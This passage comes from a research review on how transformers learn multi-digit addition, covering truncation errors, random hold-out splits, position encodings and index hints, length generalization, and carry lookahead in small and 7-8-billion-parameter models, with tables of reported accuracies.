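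In general, ignoring the extra digits is harmless if $p$ divides $10^n$. Otherwise, the answer is correct only when the lost amount happens to be a multiple of $p$. For long enough operands, this gives an accuracy of about

$$\frac{\gcd(p, 10^n)}{p},$$

where gcd stands for the greatest common divisor. With $p = 150$ and $n = 4$, the greatest common divisor is 50, so the model should get a third of the answers right.

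At some lengths the predicted accuracy is exactly zero. With $p = 101$ and two five-digit operands, the leading digits add up to between 2 and 18, and the answer is correct only if they add up to a multiple of 101. With $p = 201$, even six-digit operands are too short, because their two leading digits give numbers that add up to at most 198. The measured accuracies fit these predictions well:

| Modulus | Predicted accuracy for long operands | Five digits | Six digits | Seven digits |
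|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 100% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| 150 | 33.3% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 32.3% |
| 101 | 0.99%, but 0% at five digits | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 201 | 0.50%, but 0% at five and six digits | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The decline to 93.7% for a modulus of 200 suggests that the models don't ignore unfamiliar digits perfectly. But the overall pattern would be very hard to explain if they were making random errors.

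The models for 100 and 101 both use only the last four digits, yet on longer operands one scores 100% and the other about 1%. This difference comes from the task. A perfect score on nine-digit operands therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to handle nine digits.

### Why a random hold-out split tests so little

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a very small transformer on all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 00 to 99. A training sum looked like 49+07=056, with the answer's digits in their usual order. These sums include all 200 column cases (combinations of two digits and an incoming carry), so if the model fails on three-digit sums, the reason cannot be a column case missing from training.

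However, all 200 cases occur in the tens column and none in a hundreds column, because the training operands have no hundreds digits. The training sums therefore include every case needed by a model that uses one procedure for all columns, but they give a model that learns each column separately no examples of adding hundreds digits.

The most common test of generalization is weak here. Researchers often set aside a random fifth of the data and test the trained model on it, but the remaining sums will almost certainly include every column case that the test requires. For example, by the same count, a tens column with the digits 3 and 4 and an incoming carry occurs in 45 of the 10,000 sums. The chance that all 45 end up in the held-out fifth is about $0.2^{45}$, which is effectively zero.

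Shintani checked this with a simple program that stores the column cases it has encountered and looks them up. The program got 100% of the held-out sums right. A random split can therefore expose a model that has memorized whole sums, but it shows little else. The same limit applies to the near-perfect scores that Xu and colleagues measured on new three-digit sums.

Splits that remove a whole kind of sum are more demanding. When Shintani held out every sum with certain pairs of units digits, the look-up program scored 0%. Letting it use 3 + 8 to answer 8 + 3 raised this to 85%. When he held out sums with sustained carry chains, it scored 0% whether or not it could swap digits this way. These scores show which splits require more than familiar column cases, though they come from the look-up program and not from a transformer.

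### Three-digit sums after complete two-digit training

Shintani then examined why his transformers failed on three-digit sums. Whenever he found a likely cause, he added training data aimed at it and checked what still went wrong. For most of these additions, he also trained a control model on the same amount of extra data without the relevant content. The controls matter because extra training alone might improve the scores.

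**Layout.** The starting model had one layer and a learned absolute position encoding. It got 92% of the two-digit sums exactly right, averaged over five training runs. When Shintani added a leading zero to every number, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. The sums were the same, but nearly every character had moved. The third character, which had always been a plus sign, was now a digit, and the end of the answer extended into positions the model had never used.

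The model's mistakes here don't seem to follow a simple rule like the truncation in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Even when Shintani supplied the correct earlier characters, the model predicted the next character correctly only about 20% of the time, although every answer in this test begins with 0. Simplified versions of two position schemes designed for arithmetic raised this figure to 33% and 36%, but the models still got almost no complete answers right.

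The only change that made a large difference was adding the padded sums to the training data, which raised exact match on them to 44%. This is not generalization, because the test sums were now part of the training set. Accuracy on the original two-digit format fell to 59%, so the model had trouble learning both layouts. It still failed on every three-digit sum that had no carry into the hundreds.

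**The carry flag.** In all these training sums, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 if it doesn't. A model can therefore treat the hundreds digit as a carry flag. Such a model would write 1 in the hundreds instead of 4 for 289 + 173 = 462, and 0 instead of 5 for 241 + 320 = 561. Xu and colleagues' theory predicts this behaviour for the first column beyond the training operands.

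To test this, Shintani started with a model trained on both layouts and compared the scores it gave to the flag digit and the true digit. The flag digit scored 99 to 288 points higher, depending on the kind of sum. In a control trained on additional copies of familiar sums, the flag digit still scored 102 to 336 points higher. After training on the same number of examples aimed at the carry problem, the true digit scored 30 to 110 points higher. Since both received equally many new examples, the difference came from the content of those examples.

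**Joining the upper and lower digits.** The repaired model got the first two digits of the answer right in 31% to 69% of three-digit sums, up from at most 4%, but it got the whole answer right in only 2.5% to 4.5%. Even when the first two digits were correct, the other two were both correct only 5% to 8% of the time. This is surprising because the model had practised the last two columns from the beginning.

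Shintani next took a model that had already learned to avoid the carry-flag error and trained it further on one of four equal-sized batches of new data. One batch was a control, and the other three taught the upper digits alone, the lower digits alone, or the lower digits together with the correct upper digits.

| Final batch of training data | No carry into the hundreds | Carry into the hundreds | Carry into the thousands |
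|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| Upper digits only | 32.6% | 41.4% | 37.9% |
| Lower digits only | 39.6% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Lower digits with correct upper digits | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |

Teaching the digits together worked best on every kind of sum. It also worked best in a two-layer model, where it raised exact match to 72–75%. But the comparison isolates only the effect of the final batch. Even the control scored far higher than the models in the carry-flag experiment, so much of the overall improvement must have come from other training.

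The model probably fails because it writes the highest digits first. All the padded answers in its original training began with 00 or 01, so if it correctly begins the answer to 241 + 320 with 05, it has to continue from a beginning that wasn't in that training. In column addition, the last two digits don't depend on the hundreds, so an unfamiliar beginning should make no difference. This failure is therefore better evidence against a unified algorithm than the layout failure, which might only show that the model couldn't locate the digits.

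After this repair, most of the two-layer model's mistakes were in the tens digit alone. Among wrong answers whose first two digits were correct, 95% to 97% had only the tens digit wrong. In a separate experiment with ten training runs, a model trained on data aimed at these errors reached 82.2% exact match on sums with a carry into the thousands, compared with 66.4% for the control. It did better than the control in nine of the ten runs.

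Shintani describes the remaining fault as an error whose direction depends on the carry. Without the repair, the tens digit was on average about two too low when the tens column produced no carry, and a little over one too high when it did. But guessing would produce a similar pattern. If the operands are random, the correct tens digit averages about 6 when the column produces no carry and about 3 when it does. A random digit averages 4.5, so it would tend to be too low without a carry and too high with one. The success of the repair shows that the tens digit was a real weak point, but the direction of the errors is not strong evidence of a specific fault in carrying.

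### What a score of zero leaves open

Xu and colleagues' three-digit models clearly had a working method for adding three columns. A model that answers 1,054 to 1,349 + 2,705 must have added 349 and 705 and carried correctly into the thousands. It scores zero because it ignores the thousands digits of both operands.

The errors are much weaker evidence about how the model adds the digits it does use. Because it ignores the thousands digits, each of the 100 million pairs reduces to one of a million sums of numbers below 1,000, all of which it can already do. The test is therefore out of distribution only in digits that don't affect the answer. A general column procedure that can't access the thousands digits would answer 1,054, and so would three separately learned columns or an ensemble of heuristics that is accurate for numbers below 1,000.

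Other evidence on this question is mixed. In their 2024 experiments, Xu and colleagues tracked how well models learned each digit of the answer during training and found almost no correlation between columns, which suggests that the models learned the columns fairly independently. Lee and colleagues' result with the missing 5 suggests that models can transfer some knowledge between columns, unless they were interpolating between 4 and 6. A more direct test would be to give a truncating model a few examples with non-zero thousands digits. A model with a shared procedure might need only enough examples to learn where the new digits are, while one that learns each column separately would need to relearn the digit facts for the new column.

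Shintani's near-zero score on padded sums shows that the model's method depended on where the characters stood, because the model could answer most of these sums in their original layout. The score doesn't show what the method was. Real three-digit sums also required the model to add two digits in the hundreds place, which it had learned to use only for a carry.

A score of zero is even harder to interpret when several things change at once. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained six-layer models with rotary position encodings to write out intermediate steps before each answer. One model got 510 of 514 sums with up to three digits right and none of 486 four-digit sums. Kasliwal names the tokenizer as a possible cause, because it represents many two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens but splits four-digit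 numbers irregularly. The model had also never needed to write a step for adding thousands. It may have failed for either of these reasons or because it hadn't learned addition. The result also comes from a single training run.

### What very small models can show about large ones

Small transformers can add correctly. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public challenge to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. By April 2026, one entry with a single layer and 62 trained parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) had reached 100% accuracy on the test. Another entry used 10 parameters, set by hand, and *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports a design with five. The hand-built models show that a tiny transformer can represent addition, and the trained ones show that training can find a solution nearly as small. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*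 (2024), 29 of 46 small models exceeded 99.99% accuracy on numbers of up to 13 digits, after training with extra examples of rare cases. These scores don't measure how the models would handle numbers longer than those in their task.

So the failures in this section don't show that small transformers can't add. But limited capacity may have contributed to Shintani's results, since his starting model got 8% of its own training sums wrong. A larger model that had learned those sums perfectly might fail in a different order or avoid some of the problems. Shintani repeated the test of joining upper and lower digits with two-layer models, but not the whole sequence of repairs across a range of model sizes.

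Xu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that their findings might extend to large language models, because the truncation persisted in all three model sizes they tested. This is weak evidence, since all three models had learned from the same kind of data, with zeros in every column beyond the third. Large models learn from text that contains many numbers in the thousands and millions and rarely pads them to a fixed width. That text lacks the specific cause of the truncation, so there is little reason to expect a large model to give 1,054 as the answer to 1,349 + 2,705.

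Whenever two procedures agree on all the training data, a model of any size may learn the one its developers didn't intend. With a small model, researchers can list the columns that never varied in the training sums and predict the resulting errors, but with a large model they would have to work backwards from the errors. If its answers to very long sums regularly lacked their leading digits, or had a 0 or 1 where the sum of two digits should be, these experiments would suggest a possible cause.

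## Training for longer operands: position encodings, formats and random seeds

Shintani's model failed on sums it could otherwise solve when leading zeros shifted their digits, so a model's failure on longer operands may come more from trouble locating the digits than from trouble adding them. Length-generalization experiments can help distinguish these causes. Researchers train a model on operands of up to $n$ digits, test it on longer ones, and change one feature of the training at a time, such as the position encoding or digit order. If a change lets the model handle longer operands, it probably supplied something the model had lacked.

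Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, divide column addition into finding the right pair of digits and adding them with the incoming carry. Adding involves the same 200 cases however long the operands are, but finding the digits gets harder as the operands grow. The researchers consider this the main obstacle.

Random slips would make accuracy fall gradually with length, so a drop from 100% to zero within a few digits needs another explanation.

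### Relative encodings and priming

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to five digits. The models read the whole problem and produced every digit of the answer at once. All of them added five-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. With absolute position encodings, the best model got 3.1% of six-digit problems right, and none could add ten-digit numbers. With relative encodings, the best results were 99.9% on ten-digit problems and 98.3% on 15-digit problems, but only 21.3% on 20-digit problems.

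Carrying does not explain the difference. Jelassi and colleagues repeated the experiment using addition without carries, where 99 and 35 give 24, and the models with absolute encodings still failed. These models almost always got the five leftmost digits right. Each number began at the left edge of a fixed-width slot, so those were the positions that had held digits in training. Xu and colleagues' truncating model, whose numbers were aligned on the right, made the opposite error and used only the last three digits.

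Models with relative encodings learned the middle digits of the answer at the same time, while those with absolute encodings seemed to learn each position independently. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that the relative encodings may have led to a single algorithm for all positions, but columns of equal difficulty might also improve together if a model learned each one separately.

Relative encodings did not help consistently. Moving to a larger network cut accuracy on 15-digit sums from 97% to 47% with one relative encoding, but raised it from 25% to 88% with another.

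For multiplication, relative encodings barely helped, so Jelassi and colleagues tried "priming", adding a few long examples to the training set. When 50 of the 5,000 training examples had a 35-digit operand, the model learned to multiply 35-digit numbers by three-digit numbers almost perfectly. But priming with 35-digit operands helped only at 35 digits, and priming with even lengths helped only at even lengths. A fully general procedure would also work at odd lengths, so at least part of what the primed model learned must have been specific to each length.

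### Helping the model match digits

Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter transformer that wrote one digit at a time, and they combined four aids. They reversed the operands and the answer. They added "index hints", letters that label the columns, so that the model could find a matching digit by looking for the same letter. With these hints, 42 + 39 = 81 became a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 before reversal. They used a relative position encoding called FIRE, which learns how attention should depend on distance, and they randomized the positions during training to cover larger distances.

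The best of ten models trained on operands of up to 40 digits got over 98% of 100-digit sums right. Without index hints, none of the four encodings tested generalized well. On 11-digit sums, models trained on up to ten digits often added digits from a neighbouring column. Writing matching digits side by side in the question only moved the errors to neighbouring positions in the answer.

A more direct aid is to build the columns into the position encoding. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) numbered the digits of each operand from its own start. They wrote numbers in reverse, so all units digits shared one position and all tens digits shared the next. They trained on operands of up to 20 digits, and their models reached 92.9% average accuracy on longer operands of up to 100 digits. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when they also fed the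 input into every layer and used a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. Some of their models could add 120-digit numbers.

In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar method. For 653 + 049 = 0702, the model writes the answer in reverse, as 2070, and the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 all share one position number. After training on up to 30 digits, the median accuracy of eight models stayed above 95% for sums of up to 200 digits. In the researchers' own implementation, index hints did not work beyond 50 digits and failed completely from 70. The models never trained on 200-digit sums, but Cho and colleagues used the loss on such sums to choose which version of each model to evaluate, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

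Position coupling makes it fairly easy to see how a small transformer could add. To write the 7 in 0702, the model needs 6 + 0 and the carry from the tens. The tens digits, 5 and 4, add up to 9, so they alone do not determine whether there is a carry. This case causes trouble for a short lookahead. With reversed output, however, the model has already written a 0 in the tens place, so the column sum must have been 10 and there is a carry.

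Cho and colleagues built a transformer by hand that works this way, with one layer and two attention heads, the parts of a layer that each collect information from chosen tokens. They proved that it can add operands of up to

$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

digits, where $d$ is the length of the vector that represents each token. A vector of 37 numbers would be enough for 1,022 digits. In a trained one-layer model, one head attended to the two digits to be added and the other to the three digits of the previous column, as in the hand-built version. Attention patterns show where a model gets its information and not what it does with it, but this is still good evidence that the model used the relevant digits in the same way in every column.

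### Extending the range through related tasks

Later work found that a model can also learn to add longer numbers by training on a different task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with rotary encodings on reversed addition of up to 16 digits. Models trained only on addition could not add longer numbers, but some that also trained on subtraction of up to 32 digits could add 32-digit numbers. Training on two simpler tasks together, adding each column without carries and marking where carries occur, had a similar effect. Accuracy on addition remained low beyond 32 digits.

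Seeing longer inputs is not enough to produce the effect. As a control, Cai and colleagues trained the model to copy the first operand of 32-digit problems in the same layout, and addition did not improve. Copying requires the model to handle distant positions but not to match digits from two operands. The successful tasks do require matching, so it is probably a large part of what transferred. When transfer worked, the model used similar attention heads for both arithmetic tasks.

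Initial training on ordinary text and code can also help a model generalize to longer sums. Cai and colleagues taught reversed addition to versions of a 360-million-parameter language model taken from different stages of that training, and the versions that had trained longer generalized better. This makes the term "out of distribution" harder to apply to large models, which might learn to handle long operands from material that contains no long sums.

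| Study | Main aid | Longest training operands | Results on longer operands | Reported runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | Relative encoding | 5 digits | Up to 98.3% at 15 digits | Mean of three |
| Zhou, Alon and colleagues | Index hints, reversal and FIRE | 40 digits | Over 98% at 100 digits | Best of ten |
| McLeish and colleagues | Digit-aligned encoding in a looped model | 20 digits | 99.1% on average up to 100 digits | Mean of three |
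| Cho and colleagues | Position coupling | 30 digits | Over 95% up to 200 digits | Median of eight |
| Cai and colleagues | Related tasks with 32 digits | 16 digits | Good up to about 32 digits in some runs | Five, with varied results |

The 2023 and 2024 figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the difficulty remains. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tests looped models on binary addition with up to 60 digits after training on fewer than 20. It still describes ordinary transformers as struggling with this task without index hints. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that large extensions in length are still hard to achieve reliably, even with careful tuning.

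### The errors that remain

Jelassi and colleagues analysed a model that got 57% of 20-digit sums right. Almost all its failures were on sums with at least three carries, at least two of them in a row. This doesn't show that carrying caused the failures, because nearly all random 20-digit sums have such carries. Over 99.9% have at least three, and about 98.5% have two in a row. Errors unrelated to carrying would also fall almost entirely on these sums. In a test of 10,000 random sums, fewer than ten would have fewer than three carries, which is too few to show whether the model was more accurate on them.

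A more informative finding is that additional carries and longer carry chains made no further difference. Random 20-digit sums typically have between 6 and 14 carries. A model that lost carries at random would have done worse on sums with 14 than on sums with 6, and one with a short lookahead would have done worse on long chains.

The model's wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly in the first two places. The problem therefore seems to have been specific to those positions, since a general failure to carry correctly would have caused errors in other columns too.

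Zhou, Alon and colleagues found a different pattern in their models with FIRE encodings. Errors were about equally common with and without a carry. About half the columns in a random sum receive a carry, so this is what you would expect if the errors were unrelated to carrying. On average, the errors were spread fairly evenly along the answer. Excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, over 90% of the wrong 100-digit answers had just one wrong digit.

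A column procedure that makes occasional errors would produce roughly this figure. Suppose the model computes each carry from the previous column's operand digits and the answer digit it wrote there, as Cho and colleagues' hand-built transformer does. A wrong answer digit can then make the next carry wrong only when that column's operand digits sum to 9, which is true of one column in ten. About nine in ten errors should therefore affect only one digit. The match is encouraging but loose, and a set of narrow local rules could also produce single-digit errors.

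In Brown and VanLehn's terms for pupils' errors, Jelassi and colleagues' model had something like a bug, while Zhou, Alon and colleagues' models made slips. But the models had very different tasks. Jelassi and colleagues' model had to resolve every carry in 20 columns at once, whereas the others had labelled columns and could work from the units upwards, with the previous digit already written. The error patterns may reflect these differences in format more than any difference in what the models learned about addition, so neither pattern should be taken as a description of how transformers add in general.

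Averages over several models can also hide systematic errors. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that some individual versions of their models tended to make errors at particular positions, although the errors were spread fairly evenly on average. Averaging the answers of a whole class would have hidden the pupils' bugs in the same way. The lack of a systematic pattern was specific to FIRE. With the other encodings, models often failed to identify where the sum started or ended and stopped writing too early.

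### The same training, different procedures

Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. All ten learned the training lengths perfectly, with almost no training error. According to McLeish and colleagues' summary of the results on longer sums, the best model was nearly perfect at 100 digits, while the worst scored 0% at 90 digits.

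The order of the training examples also mattered. In a further test with three sets of starting weights and five data orders, models with the same starting weights often performed very differently, although some starting weights worked well with every order. Accuracy on long sums rose and fell during training, while accuracy on familiar lengths hardly changed. Cai and colleagues saw similar swings in the 17- to 32-digit range.

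These differences are strong evidence that the training data do not determine what a model learns. Several procedures fit sums of up to 40 digits equally well, and which one a model learns depends on chance. A single failed run therefore doesn't show that transformers can't learn general addition from such data. Success in the best of ten runs shows that a transformer can learn it, but not that it usually does.

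Making the model larger does not reliably help. Zhou, Alon and colleagues compared models with 25 million and 268 million parameters and found mixed results. A model with 5 million parameters got 80% of 100-digit sums right, more than the largest model did. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites a similar result from 2021, when models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit sums could not add 20-digit numbers.

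### Short programs and length generalization

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) tried to predict on which tasks transformers will generalize to longer inputs. They used RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the computations a transformer can perform. A RASP program has no loops or branches and must work for inputs of any length. RASP-L is a version of the language without the operations the researchers consider hard to learn. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer.

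They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize in length under three conditions:

- One transformer can represent the correct solution for inputs of every length.
- The solution is simple enough to write as a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

The idea behind the conjecture is that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. Counting from one number to another, for example, takes only a short program that outputs the last number plus one until it reaches the target. Models trained on counting sequences of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of up to 150.

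Ordinary addition is harder because the model has to calculate where the matching digits are. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) describes the hypothesis that programs that do arithmetic on positions may not generalize to longer inputs. Index hints replace this calculation with a search for a matching letter, and reversed answers remove the need to look ahead. With such changes, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues got addition to work on operands about 1.5 times as long as those in training. The conjecture therefore explains why help with matching digits makes such a difference, which counting carries does not explain.

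The conjecture is about which tasks generalize. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues call it "phenomenological" and do not claim that a successful model's weights resemble the RASP-L program. They classified tasks as "hard" when they could not write a simple program for them, but someone else might find one. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also objects that a large, randomly initialized transformer probably mixes many computations together, so training may not easily find a short program even if one exists.

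*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves part of the conjecture using a related language, C-RASP, in which programs work largely by counting. If a C-RASP program can solve a task, transformers that learn in a certain idealized way will generalize on it. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that in experiments on a range of tasks, models generalized on those that a version of C-RASP could express and failed on the others, which is consistent with the theory. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive one its authors know of.

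The guarantee applies to an idealized learner, which *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes as a series of transformers that are trained on longer and longer inputs and eventually settle on one algorithm. Real training stops at a fixed length, and the theorem does not establish whether 10, 40 or 4,000 digits would be enough. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* reports a proof that no method can calculate a sufficient length for every C-RASP program. A bound on that length exists for a restricted version of the language, but it is exponential.

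In Zhou, Alon and colleagues' experiments, models trained on up to 10 digits did not generalize to longer operands at all. Models trained on up to 20 digits generalized to 25, those trained on up to 30 generalized to 45, and those trained on up to 40 generalized to 100. Someone who had run only the 10-digit experiment might have concluded from its failure that this kind of model could not learn a general procedure.

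### Does failure on long sums mean there is no algorithm?

Wei (2026) takes the strictest view in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*. Wei argues that because addition has no exceptions, any accuracy below 100% proves that a model has learned a statistical pattern instead of the rule.

People who know how to add still make careless mistakes, which is why Brown and VanLehn separated slips from bugs. Zhou, Alon and colleagues' best model got about 98% of 100-digit sums right. If its errors on different digits were independent, it got roughly one digit in 5,000 wrong. Under Wei's criterion, this model would fall in the same category as one that gets every long sum wrong, although it could easily be running a column procedure with a little noise. The criterion is reasonable for judging whether a model is reliable enough to replace a calculator, but it is a poor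 guide to how the model works.

Failures caused by misalignment are also compatible with a general way of adding, and the best evidence for this comes from the wrong answers. Similar models trained with position coupling can add 200-digit numbers, which shows that a transformer can learn a procedure that works at that length. Because those models were trained differently, their success doesn't show that the failing models had already learned most of that procedure.

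### Does success on long sums mean there is one?

*Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* (Patriota, 2024) reports 100% accuracy on more than a thousand sums with operands of up to 1,000 digits. However, the network never processes a whole sum at once. Ordinary code gives it one pair of digits at a time, along with its output for the previous column. For 79 + 14, the network first receives 9 and 4 and outputs 13. It then receives 13, 7 and 1 and outputs 9. The code joins the last digit of each output to form the answer, 93.

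There are only 100 pairs of digits and 20 possible previous outputs, so about 2,100 inputs cover every column, and a look-up table could replace the network. The system as a whole clearly runs a general algorithm, but the code aligns the digits, orders the steps and repeats them, so the network only had to learn what happens in a single column.

Wei's own model learned binary addition from 16-digit examples and added numbers with a million binary digits without error, including sums in which one carry crosses the entire number. It is a cellular automaton, a system that applies one local rule at every position repeatedly until nothing changes, and it has only 99 trainable parameters. The model learned the local rule in training, but its design guarantees that the same rule applies at every position, so its success on long sums does not show that it learned to apply the rule everywhere.

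Digit-aligned transformers have to do more of the computation themselves, but their training also covers more positions than the length of the operands suggests. McLeish and colleagues started each training sum at a random position between 1 and 100. With operands of up to 20 digits, the models encountered digits at positions up to 119, which is almost exactly where their reported range ends. Cho and colleagues also used random starting positions and set the range so that the models could handle 200 digits. Zhou, Alon and colleagues used 102 letters as index hints, which likewise covered the 100-digit test.

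These models have therefore not trained on sums as long as 200 digits, but they have practised adding at every column position such a sum uses. A model that had learned a separate addition table for each position could also succeed. This seems unlikely for a small one-layer model, particularly given the regular attention patterns that Cho and colleagues found, but the accuracy figures alone do not rule it out. A better test would leave some digit pairs out of some positions during training, for example by never adding 7 and 8 at positions 50 to 60, much as Lee and colleagues removed the digit 5 from one column.

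## Sums with rare carry patterns

Researchers can distinguish errors caused by carries from errors caused by length by keeping the operands at a familiar length and varying only the carries. If a model adds most three-digit numbers correctly but fails when a carry passes through the tens, it probably isn't failing because it has trouble locating the digits.

### What random tests leave out

Long carry chains are rare in random sums because only one pair of digits in ten adds up to 9 and lets a carry through. Even a carry that starts in the units and crosses only the tens occurs in 4.5% of three-digit sums, so a model could get the hundreds digit wrong in every such sum and still score 95.5% on a random test. A carry that starts in the units and crosses the next three columns occurs about once in 2,200 sums, so a random test of 1,000 sums would probably not contain one.

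Researchers construct test sums with the carries they want. These sums can be hard without being out of distribution. For example, the tens digits add up to 9 in one random sum in ten, so a model trained on many three-digit sums has almost certainly seen plenty of such sums.

### Sums that need two columns of lookahead

Baeumel and colleagues tested whether language models look only one column to the right when they write a digit. They used three openly available models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit per token, while Llama-3-8B usually writes three.

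Baeumel and colleagues first trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a quantity from a network's internal activations. When Mistral and Gemma were about to write the hundreds digit of the answer, the probes could read that digit accurately and the tens digit less well. They were right about the units digit less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The researchers concluded that the models disregard the units at this stage. But the only information a model needs from the units to write the hundreds digit is whether they produce a carry, which these probes did not test.

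The answers themselves are better evidence. Baeumel and colleagues built five sets of 100 sums, each with a different carry pattern, and measured how often the models got the hundreds digit right:

| Carry pattern | Example | One-column lookahead | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | Correct | 100% | 99% |
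| Carry starts in the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | Correct | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9 and pass on a carry | 246 + 155 = 401 | Guess | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9 with no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | Guess | 71% | 86% |

Both models had trouble with sums where one column isn't enough to determine the carry. They made almost no mistakes on the other sums, including those with carries, so the errors are hard to explain as general unreliability.

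However, the models did much better than guessing. When the tens digits add up to 9, a model that ignores the units digits has no way to predict whether there will be a carry. If it adds a carry in 60% of these cases, it should get about 60% of the carrying sums right and 40% of the others. The two accuracies should add up to about 100% however often it adds a carry. They add up to 148% for Mistral and 167% for Gemma, which is far too high to be explained by sampling error, so both models must have used some information about the units.

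In a later version of the paper, which replaces Gemma-7B with two Gemma-2 models, Baeumel and colleagues describe one-column lookahead as an upper bound on performance and put that bound at 97.4% for the first digit, yet Gemma-2-9B reached 98.8%. One-column lookahead would score only about 95% on random digits, so the model exceeded it by more than the 1.4-point gap suggests.

They also looked at what the models wrote after a wrong first digit. For 246 + 155 = 401, a model that began with 3 tended to write 391. For 256 + 142 = 398, a model that began with 4 tended to write 400. Dropping the carry from the units column could explain 391, but no carry mistake can turn the final 8 of 398 into a 0. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the models produce later digits so as to keep the answer close to the correct total. If so, the models compute the total's approximate size as well as adding columns.

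Llama-3 got the hundreds digit right in at least 99% of the sums in every set. It writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it must compute all three digits at once. To test carries across tokens, Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums such as 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, where a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds into the thousands. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply. They conclude that Llama-3 also looks only one column ahead, but 246 + 155 requires two columns of lookahead too, and Llama-3 handled it well. Its limit seems to depend on token boundaries as well as the number of columns.

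### More than two operands

Adding more than two numbers makes carries less predictable because the carry into a column can exceed 1. With four numbers, it can be as high as 3. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28. Depending on the carry from the units, the column sum could be anything from 28 to 31, so a model that uses only the tens digits can't determine whether to carry 2 or 3.

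Baeumel and colleagues calculated how often a one-column lookahead would get the first digit right if it picked blindly between the possible carries. They compared this with the models' accuracy on sums of three-digit numbers, without any worked example in the prompt:

| Operands | Predicted | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
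| 5 | 82.6% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| 7 | 71.9% | 50.7% | 35.7% |

The prediction fits better when the prompt contains a solved example. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models fall short on the longest lists because their training included few sums with so many operands. Those sums may well be out of distribution, though nobody outside the companies that trained the models can check.

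The predicted accuracy depends heavily on how a model guesses when it can't determine the carry. With three operands, the carry is in doubt when the raw column sum ends in 8 or 9. A sum ending in 8 reaches the next ten only with an incoming carry of 2, which occurs about one time in six, while a sum ending in 9 needs a carry of at least 1, which occurs about five times in six. A model that looked at only one column and always chose the likelier option would get about 97% of first digits right with three operands and about 94% with four. A short lookahead alone therefore doesn't explain the models' steeper decline.

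The units digits support the same conclusion. With four operands, Mistral got the units digit right in 64% of sums and Gemma in 58%, even though the units column never receives a carry. Some of these mistakes may follow from an earlier wrong digit, as when a model writes 400 instead of 398, but adding four digits in one column was probably a problem in itself.

### Hard carries with known training data

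For small models trained from scratch, researchers can calculate how rare a carry pattern was in training. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 10 million parameters to add two, three or four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 999 and write the answers in reverse. They then tested the models on three kinds of unusual sum.

In the hard-carry test, every column produces the largest possible carry, as in 999 + 999 = 1998. In the shared-prefix test, the operands differ only in their units digits, as in 314 + 316 + 311 + 319 = 1260. In the boundary test, the answer lies within 2 of a multiple of 1,000, as in 890 + 109 = 999. The table gives accuracy on each test and, in brackets, how often such sums would occur among random training sums.

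| Test | Two operands | Three operands | Four operands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard carry | 99.99% (1 in 8) | 99.48% (1 in 175) | 95.17% (1 in 9,400) |
| Shared prefix | 99.98% (1 in 110) | 99.15% (1 in 11,000) | 97.07% (1 in 1.1 million) |
| Boundary | 98.03% (1 in 200) | 97.22% (1 in 200) | 95.25% (1 in 200) |

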